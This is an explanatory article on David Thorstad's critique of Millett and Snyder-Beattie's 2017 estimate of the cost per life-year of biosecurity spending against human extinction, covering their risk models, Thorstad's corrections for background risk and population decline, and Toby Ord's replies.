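# Thorstad's critique of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the value of biosecurity spending

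## 2017: how Millett and Snyder-Beattie priced a future life-year

Biosecurity covers the measures that governments, health services and laboratories take against natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks of disease. Most arguments for paying for it concern people alive today. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, then researchers at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counted a further benefit: a lower chance that disease kills everyone and prevents later generations from existing. They estimated that such spending could save a year of future life for between 12 cents and $1,600. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who writes the blog Reflective Altruism, thinks the true cost is much higher. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he argued that Millett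 and Snyder-Beattie left out other ways humanity could die out, credited today's spending with securing a million-year future, and assumed a population that may never exist. Thorstad disputes the calculation and its inputs, but grants, for the sake of argument, that future lives count as much as present ones.

Both sides measure benefits in life-years, each being one year of life for one person. Since nobody knows whether a given programme will prevent a catastrophe, they use expected value, which multiplies the worth of an outcome by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 5,000 life-years counts the same as saving five for certain. Extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out within a stated period. It gets special treatment because of the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison, recounted in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, between a catastrophe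 that kills 99% of people and one that kills 100%. The extra 1% adds little to the loss if only the present generation matters, but it adds more than the other 99% if all generations matter equally, because survivors could have had descendants.

### The formula and its inputs

Millett and Snyder-Beattie divide the cost of a programme by the life-years it should save:

cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R)

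C is the cost, N is the expected number of catastrophes per century without the programme, L is the number of life-years lost in each, and R is the fraction of the risk that the programme removes. Humanity can die out only once, so for extinction N is in effect a probability, and N = 0.02 means a 2% chance per century. R is a relative cut, so removing 1% of a 2% risk leaves 1.98%, not 1%.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie based C on a World Bank estimate that bringing all human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years. They extended this to a century, allowing for cheaper maintenance and occasional upgrades, which gave about $250 billion. The World Bank expected the measures to prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie applied the same 20% to deaths from bioterrorism and biological warfare,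 but set R at only 1% for extinction because they thought anything able to kill everyone would probably have been designed to defeat medical defences. They regard the 1% as cautious but offer no data for it. The cost per life-year is inversely proportional to R, so an R of 0.1% would make every extinction figure in the paper ten times higher.

For extinction, L depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. The Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a far shorter span based on related species. *Homo erectus* survived for more than 1.6 million years, and a typical mammal species lasts one to two million. Following a 2007 paper by Jason Matheny on human extinction, they assumed 10 billion people for 1.6 million years, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ life-years, which they rounded to 10¹⁶ in their results. Later critics doubted that the population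 would stay near 10 billion. For attacks that fall short of extinction, L is the number of deaths multiplied by 50 years.

### Three estimates of N

Millett and Snyder-Beattie used historical records to estimate how often small attacks occur. They counted roughly one biological crime or terrorist incident a year, and 18 uses or possible uses of biological weapons by states between 1915 and 2000. There is no such record for extinction, so they tried three ways to estimate the risk.

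Model 1 is a survey of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, who estimated how likely various disasters were before 2100. The median estimate was 2% for extinction through an engineered pandemic and 0.05% for extinction through a natural one. These medians match the ends of Model 1's range, 0.0005 to 0.02, so the range appears to combine answers to two different questions instead of giving the low and high ends of one estimate. Millett and Snyder-Beattie concede that the answers were probably subjective and unreliable. The survey was informal and did not correct for response bias, and nobody had checked beforehand how well the participants' stated probabilities matched events.

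Model 2 starts from laboratory accidents. In a 2015 risk assessment, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance that an accident in American research on potential pandemic pathogens would start a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied by four, assuming that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States, to get 0.016% to 0.8% a year worldwide. They then supposed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, which brings the yearly risk to between 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ and 8 × 10⁻⁷, or a hundred times that per century. They call the one-in-10,000 figure, the model's only link between pandemics and extinction, "somewhat arbitrary", though also excessively conservative.

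Model 3 extrapolates from past violence. Deaths from terrorism and war roughly follow a power law, meaning each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, earlier research put the exponent at about 0.5, so an attack that kills over 1,000 people is about 30 times rarer than one that kills a single person. Extending the curve to 5 billion deaths gives a probability of (5 billion)^–0.5, or about 0.000014, per attack. Assuming one attack a year and a 10% chance that such a toll eventually leads to extinction, the yearly risk is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. For war the exponent is 0.41, so about one war in 10,000 would be that deadly. Assuming one new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons cause the deaths and a 10% chance of extinction afterwards, the yearly risk is 5 × 10⁻⁷.

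Model 3 is weak because it extrapolates far beyond its data. No attack or war has come near 5 billion deaths, and a curve that fits the observed range need not hold beyond it. The war data are also not specific to biological weapons, and both 10% steps are assumptions. One commenter on *Can a war cause human extinction?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, conceded that their own earlier estimates had been too high and that models other than a power law would imply much lower chances of an extinction-level war. But they thought the post overcorrected, and that its preferred figure was so tiny that something must have gone wrong.

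Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that the true risk could differ from these estimates by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and they give two reasons why this uncertainty is not reassuring. First, their historical data cannot capture the spread of more powerful biotechnology, which they regard as the main source of future risk. Second, when an estimate is very low, doubt about it tends to raise the expected risk. Someone who is 90% sure that a risk is one in a million, but gives a 10% chance to its being one in a thousand, should plan for a risk of about one in 10,000. This reasoning is valid, but there must be some justification for the 10%.

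### The results

With the survey's upper figure, N = 0.02, a 1% relative cut lowers the chance of extinction by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000. Multiplying that by 10¹⁶ life-years gives an expected saving of 2 trillion life-years. Dividing $250 billion by 2 trillion gives a cost of $0.125 per life-year. The other rows use the same calculation.

| Threat | N (per century) | L (loss per occurrence) | R | Cost per life-year |
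|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 100 | 1–10 deaths | 20% | $25 million–$250 million |
| Event | 10 | 100–1,000 deaths | 20% | $2.5 million–$25 million |
| Disaster | 1 | 10,000–100,000 deaths | 20% | $250,000–$2.5 million |
| Extinction, Model 1 (survey) | 0.0005–0.02 | 10¹⁶ life-years | 1% | $0.125–$5 |
| Extinction, Model 2 (laboratories) | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶–8 × 10⁻⁵ | 10¹⁶ life-years | 1% | $31–$1,600 |
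| Extinction, Model 3 (power law) | 5 × 10⁻⁵–1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 10¹⁶ life-years | 1% | $18–$50 |

Even at $1,600 per life-year, preventing extinction is more than 100 times cheaper than preventing the disasters in the third row. Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that this ranking does not depend on the programme's $250 billion cost, since a cheaper programme that cut every risk by a similar amount would lower all the prices together.

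However, the table includes nothing between 100,000 deaths and human extinction, although Millett and Snyder-Beattie's own scale of threats includes global catastrophes with 100 million deaths. Their inputs allow a rough estimate of the cost per life-year for part of this gap. Model 2 implies between 0.016 and 0.8 research-related pandemics a century, and the Gryphon report put the toll of a laboratory influenza outbreak at 4 million to 80 million deaths. With R at 20% and 50 years per life, the formula gives about $390 to $390,000 per life-year. The upper end is expensive, but the lower end falls within Model 2's range for extinction. Much of the hundredfold advantage therefore comes from comparing extinction with small attacks.

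Many governments care mainly about people alive now and in the near future, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie also calculated the price per life-year with a discount rate, which shrinks each cost and benefit by a fixed percentage for every year of delay. At 5% a year, a benefit that recurs every year forever is worth only 20 times one year's benefit. A population of ten billion that lasts indefinitely then counts for 200 billion life-years instead of 10¹⁶, or for a trillion at 1%. The price per life-year rises by less than this implies, because Millett and Snyder-Beattie discount the programme's later costs as well.

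| Cost per life-year | No discount | 1% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | $0.125–$5 | $770–$30,000 | $1,300–$52,000 |
| Model 2 | $31–$1,600 | $190,000–$9.7 million | $330,000–$16 million |
| Model 3 | $18–$50 | $110,000–$310,000 | $190,000–$500,000 |

Rich countries typically consider anything under $100,000 a reasonable price for a quality-adjusted life-year (a year of life weighted for health). Model 1's cost is below that threshold at both rates. The costs in Models 2 and 3 are above it, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that ordinary health spending is the better buy on those models. They maintain that preventing extinction is still a better buy than work on low-casualty biological threats, but their figures only partly support this. Model 2's worst case of $16 million is higher than most of the cost range for events and all of the range for disasters in the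 undiscounted table. So if the distant future is not counted, the case for extinction-focused spending depends heavily on which estimate of N one accepts.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie conclude that, within biosecurity, reducing the risk of extinction can be more cost-effective than reducing smaller biological risks, and that society should spend more on it. They do not propose abandoning other health work, and they recommend further research before anyone commits large sums on such unreliable evidence. They write that their models are useful for order-of-magnitude comparisons but not as a precise measure of the risk.

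### Is N too high?

Thorstad's objection to the estimates of N is separate from his corrections to the rest of the calculation. He made it in Part 12 of his blog series *Exaggerating the risks* and restated it briefly in Part 13 (Thorstad 2023). He observed that many of the 2017 figures are orders of magnitude below those of leading effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), and that Millett and Snyder-Beattie give little credible support even for these lower numbers. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100 at 1 in 30. That category is wider than extinction, but his figure is still about 240 times the highest estimate in Model 3. Thorstad also notes that the thousand-page government-commissioned report behind Model 2 does not mention existential risk and models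 no death toll above 80 million. This criticism is fair, since it leaves the one-in-10,000 step with no outside support.

Thorstad's claim that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's figure is less well supported. ClimateDoc, a commenter on the post, pointed out that the evidence in an earlier part of the series came from two papers, with seven authors in total, and a panel of four experts. Thorstad replied that he considered the claim uncontroversial, but that did not settle the matter.

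Larger samples exist, but they disagree. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction). Commenters under Thorstad's post cited its median estimates of the chance of extinction through an engineered pathogen by 2100, which were 1% among specialists in the field and 0.01% among superforecasters. The two groups' estimates moved further apart during the tournament. The specialists may not be typical of their profession, since about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* reports that a 2025 study of how language models might affect pandemic risk recruited people for their biosecurity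 experience instead, but only 46 of the 1,500 invited took part, and they were asked about human-caused pandemics, not extinction.

Putting the tournament figures into the 2017 formula gives a cost of 25 cents per life-year for the specialists' 1% and $25 for the superforecasters' 0.01%. Thorstad uses about $100 per life-year as the price of the best global health charities, and the formula gives that figure when N is one in 40,000 per century. The lower part of Model 2's range is below that level, but the superforecasters' median is four times as high. Doubts about N would therefore make biosecurity spending less cost-effective than those charities only if the risk were considerably smaller than even this fairly sceptical group believed.

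Thorstad raises a further difficulty with N in a footnote. The formula multiplies separate estimates of N and L, but a world with a high risk of extinction also has a shorter expected future. Suppose that two cases are equally likely: a dangerous world with N = 0.02 and 10¹⁴ life-years ahead, and a safe one with N = 0.0002 and 10¹⁶ ahead. N × L is 2 trillion in each world. The 2017 method averages N and L separately and then multiplies them, which gives about 51 trillion, about 25 times too high.

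## 2022 to 2023: adding other extinction risks and counting one century's protection

Thorstad's first two corrections build the link between extinction risk and the length of the future into the 2017 formula. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) had argued that people who think extinction is likely should usually place less value on preventing it, because averting one disaster achieves little if another will probably follow. Ord had made much the same point in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Thorstad applied the argument to Millett and Snyder-Beattie in Part 7 of a blog series on the 2022 paper. He expanded it in a second series, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, which began in May 2023, and in the working paper that July. The journal *Ethics* published the final version in October 2024 under the same title as the second series.

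Thorstad recalls that his draft said the value of reducing existential risk would, under many assumptions, be "far from astronomical". A peer reviewer found this too weak, so he wrote instead that under many assumptions short-term projects are worth more than long-term ones, even in effective altruists' own models. To support this stronger claim, he has to show that biosecurity costs more per life-year than short-term alternatives, as well as more than Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated.

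### Risk per century and risk over a billion years

Period risk is the chance of extinction within one stretch of time, here a century, and cumulative risk is the chance of extinction at any point over many centuries. Thorstad illustrates the difference with a 2013 example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, or about 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. Bostrom inferred that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) is worth at least 10⁸ lives. That is true of cumulative risk, but surviving this century secures all those lives only if humanity also survives the ten million centuries that follow. If the risk in each century is r, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − r)^10,000,000. For that chance to reach even 10⁻⁸, r must be about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ (Thorstad prints 1.6 × 10⁻⁶), roughly 100,000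 times below the 15% to 20% that many advocates of lowering extinction risk estimate for the present century. Ord replied that the project Bostrom was valuing does not have to cause this fall in risk, as long as there is some chance that risk will fall that far anyway.

### The two corrected formulas

Thorstad keeps the 2017 population of 10 billion, so each century that humanity survives adds 10¹² life-years. He divides the total risk of extinction per century, r, into a biological risk b, which takes its values from N, and a background risk n, which biosecurity spending leaves unchanged. He also assumes that r is the same in every century. Humanity then survives one century with probability 1 − r, two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected number of future life-years is

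10¹² × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = 10¹² × (1 − r)/r

Thorstad stops the sum after 10,000 centuries, but at the risk levels he considers, the later terms are too small to matter. The total is four centuries' worth of life at r = 0.2 and 99 at r = 0.01, compared with the 10,000 centuries used in the 2017 figure.

Suppose that the programme lowers biological risk by 1% in every future century. Total risk falls from r to r − 0.01b. Putting this lower risk into the same expression and subtracting the original total gives the life-years gained from a permanent reduction:

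10¹² × [1/(r − 0.01b) − 1/r] = 10¹² × 0.01b/(r(r − 0.01b))

Since 0.01b is tiny compared with r, this is almost exactly 10¹⁰ × b/r².

If the programme lowers biological risk in this century only, the chance of surviving the century rises by 0.01b. Survival is worth this century's 10¹² life-years plus the 10¹² × (1 − r)/r expected afterwards, which add up to 10¹²/r. A one-century reduction therefore gains

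10¹² × 0.01b/r

If b is 2%, as in the survey, and the total risk is 20%, a permanent reduction saves about 5 billion life-years and a one-century reduction saves 1 billion, compared with 2 trillion under the 2017 formula. At a total cost of $250 billion, each life-year costs $50 if the reduction is permanent and $250 if it lasts one century, compared with Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 12.5 cents.

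The 2017 price per life-year is 0.0025/b dollars. The new price is about 25r²/b dollars for a permanent reduction and 25r/b dollars for a one-century reduction. Whatever the value of b, the original price is therefore multiplied by 10,000r² if the reduction is permanent and by 10,000r if it lasts one century. At r = 0.01, a permanent reduction costs the same per life-year as in 2017, and a one-century reduction costs 100 times as much. At r = 0.2, the multipliers are 400 and 2,000.

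Thorstad's printed prices per life-year are below, with a corrected row for Model 1.

| | Permanent, r = 0.2 | Permanent, r = 0.01 | One century, r = 0.2 | One century, r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, as printed | $50–$200 | $0.25–$0.50 | $250–$1,000 | $13–$50 |
| Model 1, corrected | $50–$2,000 | $0.25–$5 | $250–$10,000 | $25–$500 |
| Model 2 | $12,500–$625,000 | $30–$1,500 | $60,000–$3.1 million | $3,000–$150,000 |
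| Model 3 | $7,100–$20,000 | $18–$50 | $35,000–$100,000 | $1,800–$5,000 |

The Model 1 row contains two errors. Thorstad gives the lower end of the survey range as 0.005, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie give 0.0005, so all four of his upper prices are ten times too low. His $13 figure is also impossible, because it sets b at 0.02 when the total risk, which includes b, is only 0.01. Thorstad says in a footnote to the working paper that he capped b at 0.01 for this case, which would give $25. Both errors make biosecurity look cheaper than it is on his assumptions, so correcting them helps his argument.

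The prices would rise even if there were no other risks, although Thorstad calls this the problem of background risk. If biological catastrophe were the only threat, with a 2% probability in every century, humanity would last about 50 centuries on average. A permanent reduction would then cost 50 cents per life-year and a one-century reduction $25, compared with 12.5 cents in the 2017 table. The one-century formula can't give a price below $25 at any level of risk, because b can never be larger than r.

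### Did the 2017 model assume a permanent cut?

In the working paper, Thorstad says that Millett and Snyder-Beattie valued a 1% reduction "across all time periods", and he presents the one-century version as a further correction. On his blog, however, he described R in their formula as the reduction in this century only. The blog version fits the 2017 paper better, because Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe the $250 billion as the price of "1 century's worth of global protection", and N is also a figure for one century. Their formula is a valid way to value a one-century reduction, provided that L is the future humanity can expect if it survives the century. They assumed a very long and safe future, and Thorstad's one-century formula simply replaces their 10¹⁶ life-years with 10¹²/r.

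The prices for a permanent reduction in risk also understate the cost of biosecurity, because they count the cost of protection for only one century but the benefits of protection that lasts forever. If each generation had to pay $250 billion to protect its own century, humanity would pay 1/r times on average, or five times at r = 0.2. The $50 price would then rise to $250, the same as for a one-century reduction. The two prices become equal in this way at any level of risk, so the one-century prices are the ones to use.

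Later generations also might not keep paying, which Thorstad calls an intergenerational coordination problem. Each generation bears only a small share of the loss from extinction, people tend to be impatient and only moderately altruistic, and nobody alive today can punish descendants who stop contributing. He adds that if the present generation runs a one-in-ten risk of extinction, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million per century.

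### The corrected prices compared with other spending

Under the one-century formula, the price of a life-year depends only on biology's share of total extinction risk. If that share is a quarter, a life-year costs $100 whether the total risk is 1% or 20%. The table below uses this formula to compare the corrected prices with those of three other kinds of spending. Thorstad's $100 for global health is based on a 2021 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that its best programmes save a life for several thousand dollars. The other two benchmarks come from the 2017 paper.

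| Benchmark per life-year | Biology's minimum share of total risk | Estimates that meet it at r = 0.2 | Estimates that meet it at r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best global health charities, $100 | 1 in 4 | None | Upper part of Model 1 |
| Health spending in rich countries, $100,000 | 1 in 4,000 | Models 1 and 3, top of Model 2 | All except the bottom of Model 2 |
| Cheapest ordinary biosecurity, $250,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Models 1 and 3, upper part of Model 2 | All |

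As Thorstad argues, biosecurity compares poorly with global health charities, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie never claimed it was more cost-effective than them. They compared extinction prevention with other biosecurity work and with health spending in rich countries, and on most of their estimates it still compares favorably with both. However, their claim that preventing extinction is at least 100 times more cost-effective than standard biosecurity, even on the most conservative estimate, no longer holds. On Model 2's lowest estimate, the advantage shrinks to less than twofold at r = 0.01, and at r = 0.2 preventing extinction costs over 12 times as much as the cheapest standard biosecurity.

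Thorstad's highest costs per life-year also rest on an odd combination of beliefs. His 20% figure for total risk comes from people who are pessimistic about extinction in general, while the values of b in Models 2 and 3 come from calculations that Millett and Snyder-Beattie meant to be conservative. Combining Model 2's lowest estimate with r = 0.2 means that biological risk makes up one part in 125,000 of the total. Someone could believe that, but the pessimists put the share far higher. The conference survey behind Model 1 gave medians of 19% for all risks and 2% for engineered pandemics, which implies about $240 per life-year. Ord's estimates of one in six for all existential risks and one in 30 for engineered pandemics give $125, though both cover more than extinction. On his blog, Thorstad allowed a range of $50 to $200 for the best charities, so on Ord's numbers biosecurity roughly matches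 them.

In his comparison with charity, Thorstad ignores the long-term benefits of global health work, such as economic growth, and calls this a strong concession to his opponents. He also ignores the ordinary pandemics that the $250 billion would prevent. The benefits of preventing them do not depend on how long humanity lasts, so his corrections do not change the earlier estimate of $390 to $390,000 per life-year. At r = 0.2, for any given rate of laboratory-related pandemics, saving a life-year by preventing ordinary pandemics is 8 to 160 times cheaper than saving one by preventing extinction. Someone who accepts Model 2 and Thorstad's pessimistic total could still support the programme, but mainly for the sake of people alive in this century.

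### Ord's reply: how long should humanity expect to last?

Ord agreed that if risk stays high, the benefit of avoiding extinction this century falls from "overwhelming" to "just 'large'". But he thought it reasonable for Millett and Snyder-Beattie to assume that humanity would last as long as a typical species, and more contentious to assume that risk will stay high. Another commenter asked him why he thought so, and called this the heart of the disagreement.

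The formulas support the commenter's point. A species that faces a constant extinction risk r per century survives for about 1/r centuries on average, so a lifespan of a million years corresponds to a risk of about 1 in 10,000. At that risk, the multiplier 10,000r equals 1, so Thorstad's one-century formula gives exactly the 2017 price. His pessimistic case assumes a risk 2,000 times higher. The two sides can therefore agree on the equation but disagree about future risk.

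Thorstad takes his 20% figure from estimates of the risk in the present century and applies it to every later century. This is a weakness, because the people who made those estimates need not accept that later centuries will be as dangerous. Ord, for example, puts the risk at one in six for this century and about one in two for the whole future. If every century carried a one in six risk, the total risk would pass one in two within four centuries.

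The species comparison also has problems, because no earlier mammal could engineer a pathogen and the fossil record provides little evidence about a danger that did not exist when it formed. Some of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's own estimates also conflict with the comparison. Model 2's values of N and the lower part of Model 3's range are below 1 in 10,000, and risks that low could persist for a million years without making survival for that long unlikely. The survey's 2% is 200 times that figure. It is compatible with a million-year future only if risk later falls steeply, as the time of perils hypothesis holds, and the 2017 paper does not argue that it will.

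Ord also objected to the word "mistake". Thorstad's title alludes to Parfit's "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", which criticised ways of reasoning built into common-sense morality. Ord thought Thorstad had only replaced some assumptions about risk and population with others, and that the framing was slightly insulting to his peers. This complaint is fair for L, since assuming a million-year future is optimistic but not an error. It is less convincing for the top of Model 1, where Millett and Snyder-Beattie combine a high present risk with a long future and never say that the risk has to fall later.

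### The correlation between risk and the length of the future

Ord was more interested in Thorstad's footnoted objection that the 2017 method multiplies separate estimates of N and L. Joshua Blake, a reader of the blog, had raised it. Thorstad did not pursue it, and Ord wrote that he would have liked to see it developed. Ord's interest fits his complaint about the title, because multiplying averages of related quantities is an error in the calculation itself, whichever forecast of the future one prefers.

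Thorstad makes a separate, weaker objection in the footnote. He says the quantity to estimate is the average price, E[C/(NLR)], but a funder needs the cost divided by the expected number of life-years saved. For example, a $1,000 programme that is equally likely to save one life-year or 1,000 has an average price of about $500 per life-year, but it saves about 500 life-years in expectation, at $2 each. Millett and Snyder-Beattie were right to divide by an expected benefit, even if they calculated that benefit incorrectly.

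The size of Blake's correction depends on how closely today's risk is related to later risk. If a dangerous century is a sign of many more to come, high values of N go with low values of L, and multiplying their averages produces a large overestimate. If the danger comes from a passing stage of technology, a high N today is only weakly related to how long the survivors will last, and multiplying the averages causes little error.

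## 2023 onward: how many people the future is likely to hold

Both of Thorstad's corrected formulas keep the population at 10 billion in every century humanity survives. His third correction drops that assumption. Thorstad distinguishes carrying capacity, the largest population a region could support, from the population it is likely to have. The philosopher William MacAskill, for example, represented future people as stick figures, each standing for 10 billion lives. If 10 billion people inhabit the Earth for another 500 million years and live a century each, it would take five million figures to represent them. MacAskill and Hilary Greaves also used a shorter span of 10,000 centuries, which gives 10¹⁴ lives, equivalent to the 10¹⁶ life-years in the 2017 paper.

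For most of history, food and other resources limited the population. Industrialisation loosened that limit, but the population did not grow to meet the new one because people began to have smaller families. Thorstad attributes this to women's empowerment and paid work, changing ideas about family life, and declining religiosity. Global fertility fell from over 5 children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3 in 2022, and he cites rates of 1.1 in South Korea, 1.3 in Italy and 1.4 in Japan. These trends give no reason to expect fertility to stop falling at two children per woman.

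### Twenty to thirty billion more births

Thorstad takes his main projection from *With a Whimper* (2023), by Geruso and Spears, two economists at the University of Texas at Austin. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself, because about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls and some girls die before adulthood. At 1.66 children per woman, each generation is about 81% as large as the one before. After ten generations, the population is about an eighth of its starting size. All future generations combined total little more than four times the present one, however long humanity lasts.

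Geruso and Spears follow the UN's central projection to 2100 and then assume that every country converges on the same low fertility rate. The table shows their results for five such rates. The numbers of future births follow from their estimate that about 120 billion people have been born so far.

| Children per woman | Where this rate is normal now | Share of all human births still to come | Future births | Yearly births fall below 10 million |
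|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 23% | 36 billion | 2660 |
| 1.66 | United States | 18% | 26 billion | 2445 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 15% | 21 billion | 2345 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 14% | 20 billion | 2280 |
| 1.0 | South Korea | 14% | 20 billion | 2270 |

At a fertility rate of 1.66 children per woman, the five million stick figures MacAskill uses to represent future people would fall to two or three. Geruso and Spears stress that this rate, taken from the United States in 2020, is only an illustration. Two research groups project almost exactly the same rate for the world in 2100, but neither projection covers the million years in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 2017 calculation.

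Newer work mostly strengthens the case for a decline. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to grow from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, which is 700 million fewer than it expected a decade earlier. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick (2026) argue in *Terra Incognita* that world fertility has probably already fallen below replacement. They separated a worldwide trend from country-specific ones in data for 236 countries, and found that 219 of the country trends point downwards and none is levelling off. Their model projects a peak of 9 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese outlet Red Star News (2026).

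An earlier population peak makes little difference to the total number of people over a million years, which depends mainly on whether fertility ever returns to replacement. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, conclude that persistent low fertility is likely, though uncertain. They rely on the number of children women have over their lifetimes, because policies that encourage births can raise annual figures without changing lifetime totals much. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect at most a small rebound unless society changes greatly, but they write "We do not know" about whether fertility will fully recover.

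### What a shrinking population does to the prices

Thorstad did not use these projections to recalculate the cost per life-year saved by biosecurity spending. As an illustration, 30 billion future lives of 100 years each total 3 × 10¹² life-years. Replacing 10¹⁶ with that figure in the 2017 formula raises every estimate of cost per life-year about 3,300-fold.

| | 2017 price per life-year | Price with 30 billion future lives |
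|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | $0.125–$5 | $420–$16,700 |
| Model 2 | $31–$1,600 | $104,000–$5.2 million |
| Model 3 | $18–$50 | $60,000–$167,000 |

No estimate now meets the $100 benchmark for the best global health charities. All of Model 1 and part of Model 3 still fall below the $100,000 that rich countries pay for a year of healthy life. Counting the people alive today, at 50 years each, would lower the estimated costs by about 12%.

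It would be wrong to multiply these prices by the earlier corrections for background risk. Both corrections remove the same life-years, those of the distant future, and nobody can lose them twice. Suppose that 10 billion people live through this century and the population then shrinks by a third every century, which again gives 3 × 10¹² life-years in total. With a 20% risk of extinction per century as well, surviving this century is worth

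10¹² × [1 + (2/3 × 0.8) + (2/3 × 0.8)² + …] ≈ 2.1 × 10¹² life-years

For a one-century reduction in risk, the 2017 price therefore rises about 4,700-fold. Background risk alone would raise it 2,000-fold, and the shrinking population alone would raise it 3,300-fold. Multiplying the two would give a 6.7 million-fold increase. At a 1% risk per century, the combined increase is about 3,400-fold, barely more than the population effect alone. The third correction therefore matters most to people who think later centuries will be fairly safe.

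### Will the decline last?

Groups with large families, such as some religious communities, could make up a growing share of humanity and eventually reverse the decline. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling quickly even in these groups, that children often abandon their parents' norms, and that such groups would need many centuries to become a large share of the population. Good evidence supports the first two points. Geruso and Spears divided India's population into 16 groups by education, region and religion, and found that fertility was falling in all of them. They also cite research showing that, in populations with fewer than three children per woman, differences between groups raise average fertility by only about 4%.

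The third point is much weaker over the timescale of the 2017 paper. One simulation that Geruso and Spears cite suggests that a group with persistently high fertility would take about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population. That is too slow to prevent a collapse by 2300, but it is less than a thousandth of a million years. A group of one million people that grew by 20% per generation would reach 10 billion in about 1,500 years. Thorstad adds that norms have time to change over such periods, but they could also change in favour of larger families. Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, similarly complains that Geruso and Spears's later book *After the Spike* dismisses the possibility that future generations will develop different preferences.

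New technology might also make children easier to have and raise. Thorstad replies that washing machines, disposable nappies, fertility treatment and much shorter working hours have all failed to stop the decline. This is a reason to doubt that similar improvements will stop it, but it is weaker evidence about something as different as an artificial womb. Geruso and Spears accept that such inventions may come, but doubt that anyone should count on them arriving within 300 years, before the number of scientists and engineers falls sharply.

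Demographers have a good forecasting record over decades. The UN's 1968 projection for 2000 was off by 4.6%, and its 1990 projection for 2025 by about 3.6%. Much of this accuracy comes from the fact that most of the next few decades' parents are already alive, which doesn't help forecast the year 3000. The evidence against a rebound also covers a short period. Lifetime fertility has not risen above 2 again in any of the 27 countries with good records where it fell below 1.9, but those records start with women born in 1950. Geruso and Spears call it "silly" to follow their projection down forever. They use it to show how soon humanity could become small enough to be vulnerable to other threats. In *Long-term population projections*, Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024) also modelled recoveries and found that the population's eventual stable size depends on when fertility starts to rise again.

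In his comments on Thorstad's paper, Ord defended carrying capacity as a "simple defensible rough model" of long-term population. He thought it was probably better than extending current trends for millions of years. He agreed that the estimates should include cases of permanent collapse, but said adding them would barely change the expected value.

The arithmetic largely supports Ord. Geruso and Spears cite a forecast that gives a 90% chance of fertility staying below replacement until 2300, leaving a 10% chance of a reversal. If a reversal led to the full 10¹⁶ life-years and continued decline led to 3 × 10¹², the expected total would be about 10¹⁵. The 2017 prices would then rise tenfold instead of 3,300-fold, to between $1.25 and $50 in Model 1 and between $180 and $500 in Model 3. They would rise a thousandfold only if the chance of such a reversal were below one in a thousand.

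Thorstad anticipates part of this reply. He says that someone who doubts the standard projections need not expect a population near carrying capacity, and that lowering the expected population by even "a few orders of magnitude" would matter. But a stable population of one billion, far below most estimates of what the Earth can support, would still produce 10¹⁵ life-years over a million years. Background risk gives him a better defence. If every century carries a 20% chance of extinction, even a constant population of 10 billion would produce only 5 × 10¹² life-years in expectation, so a small chance of recovery adds little to the average. Ord's reply works only if humanity also has a fair chance of surviving for a very long time.

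### Would humanity recover from a smaller catastrophe?

In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) use population models to make a different objection. They name the 2017 paper as an example of the argument, derived from Parfit, that preventing extinction deserves priority because only extinction destroys the whole future. That argument assumes that the population would recover from any lesser catastrophe. If it did not, a lesser catastrophe would also reduce the size of every later generation.

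To compare catastrophes, they divide the percentage of future lives lost by the percentage of present lives lost, and call the result the long-term value ratio. For extinction, the ratio is 1 (100% divided by 100%). They assume that governments care mostly about people alive now and have already allocated their spending so that an extra dollar saves the same number of present lives whichever catastrophe it targets. A donor who cares about all generations should then favour the catastrophe with the highest ratio.

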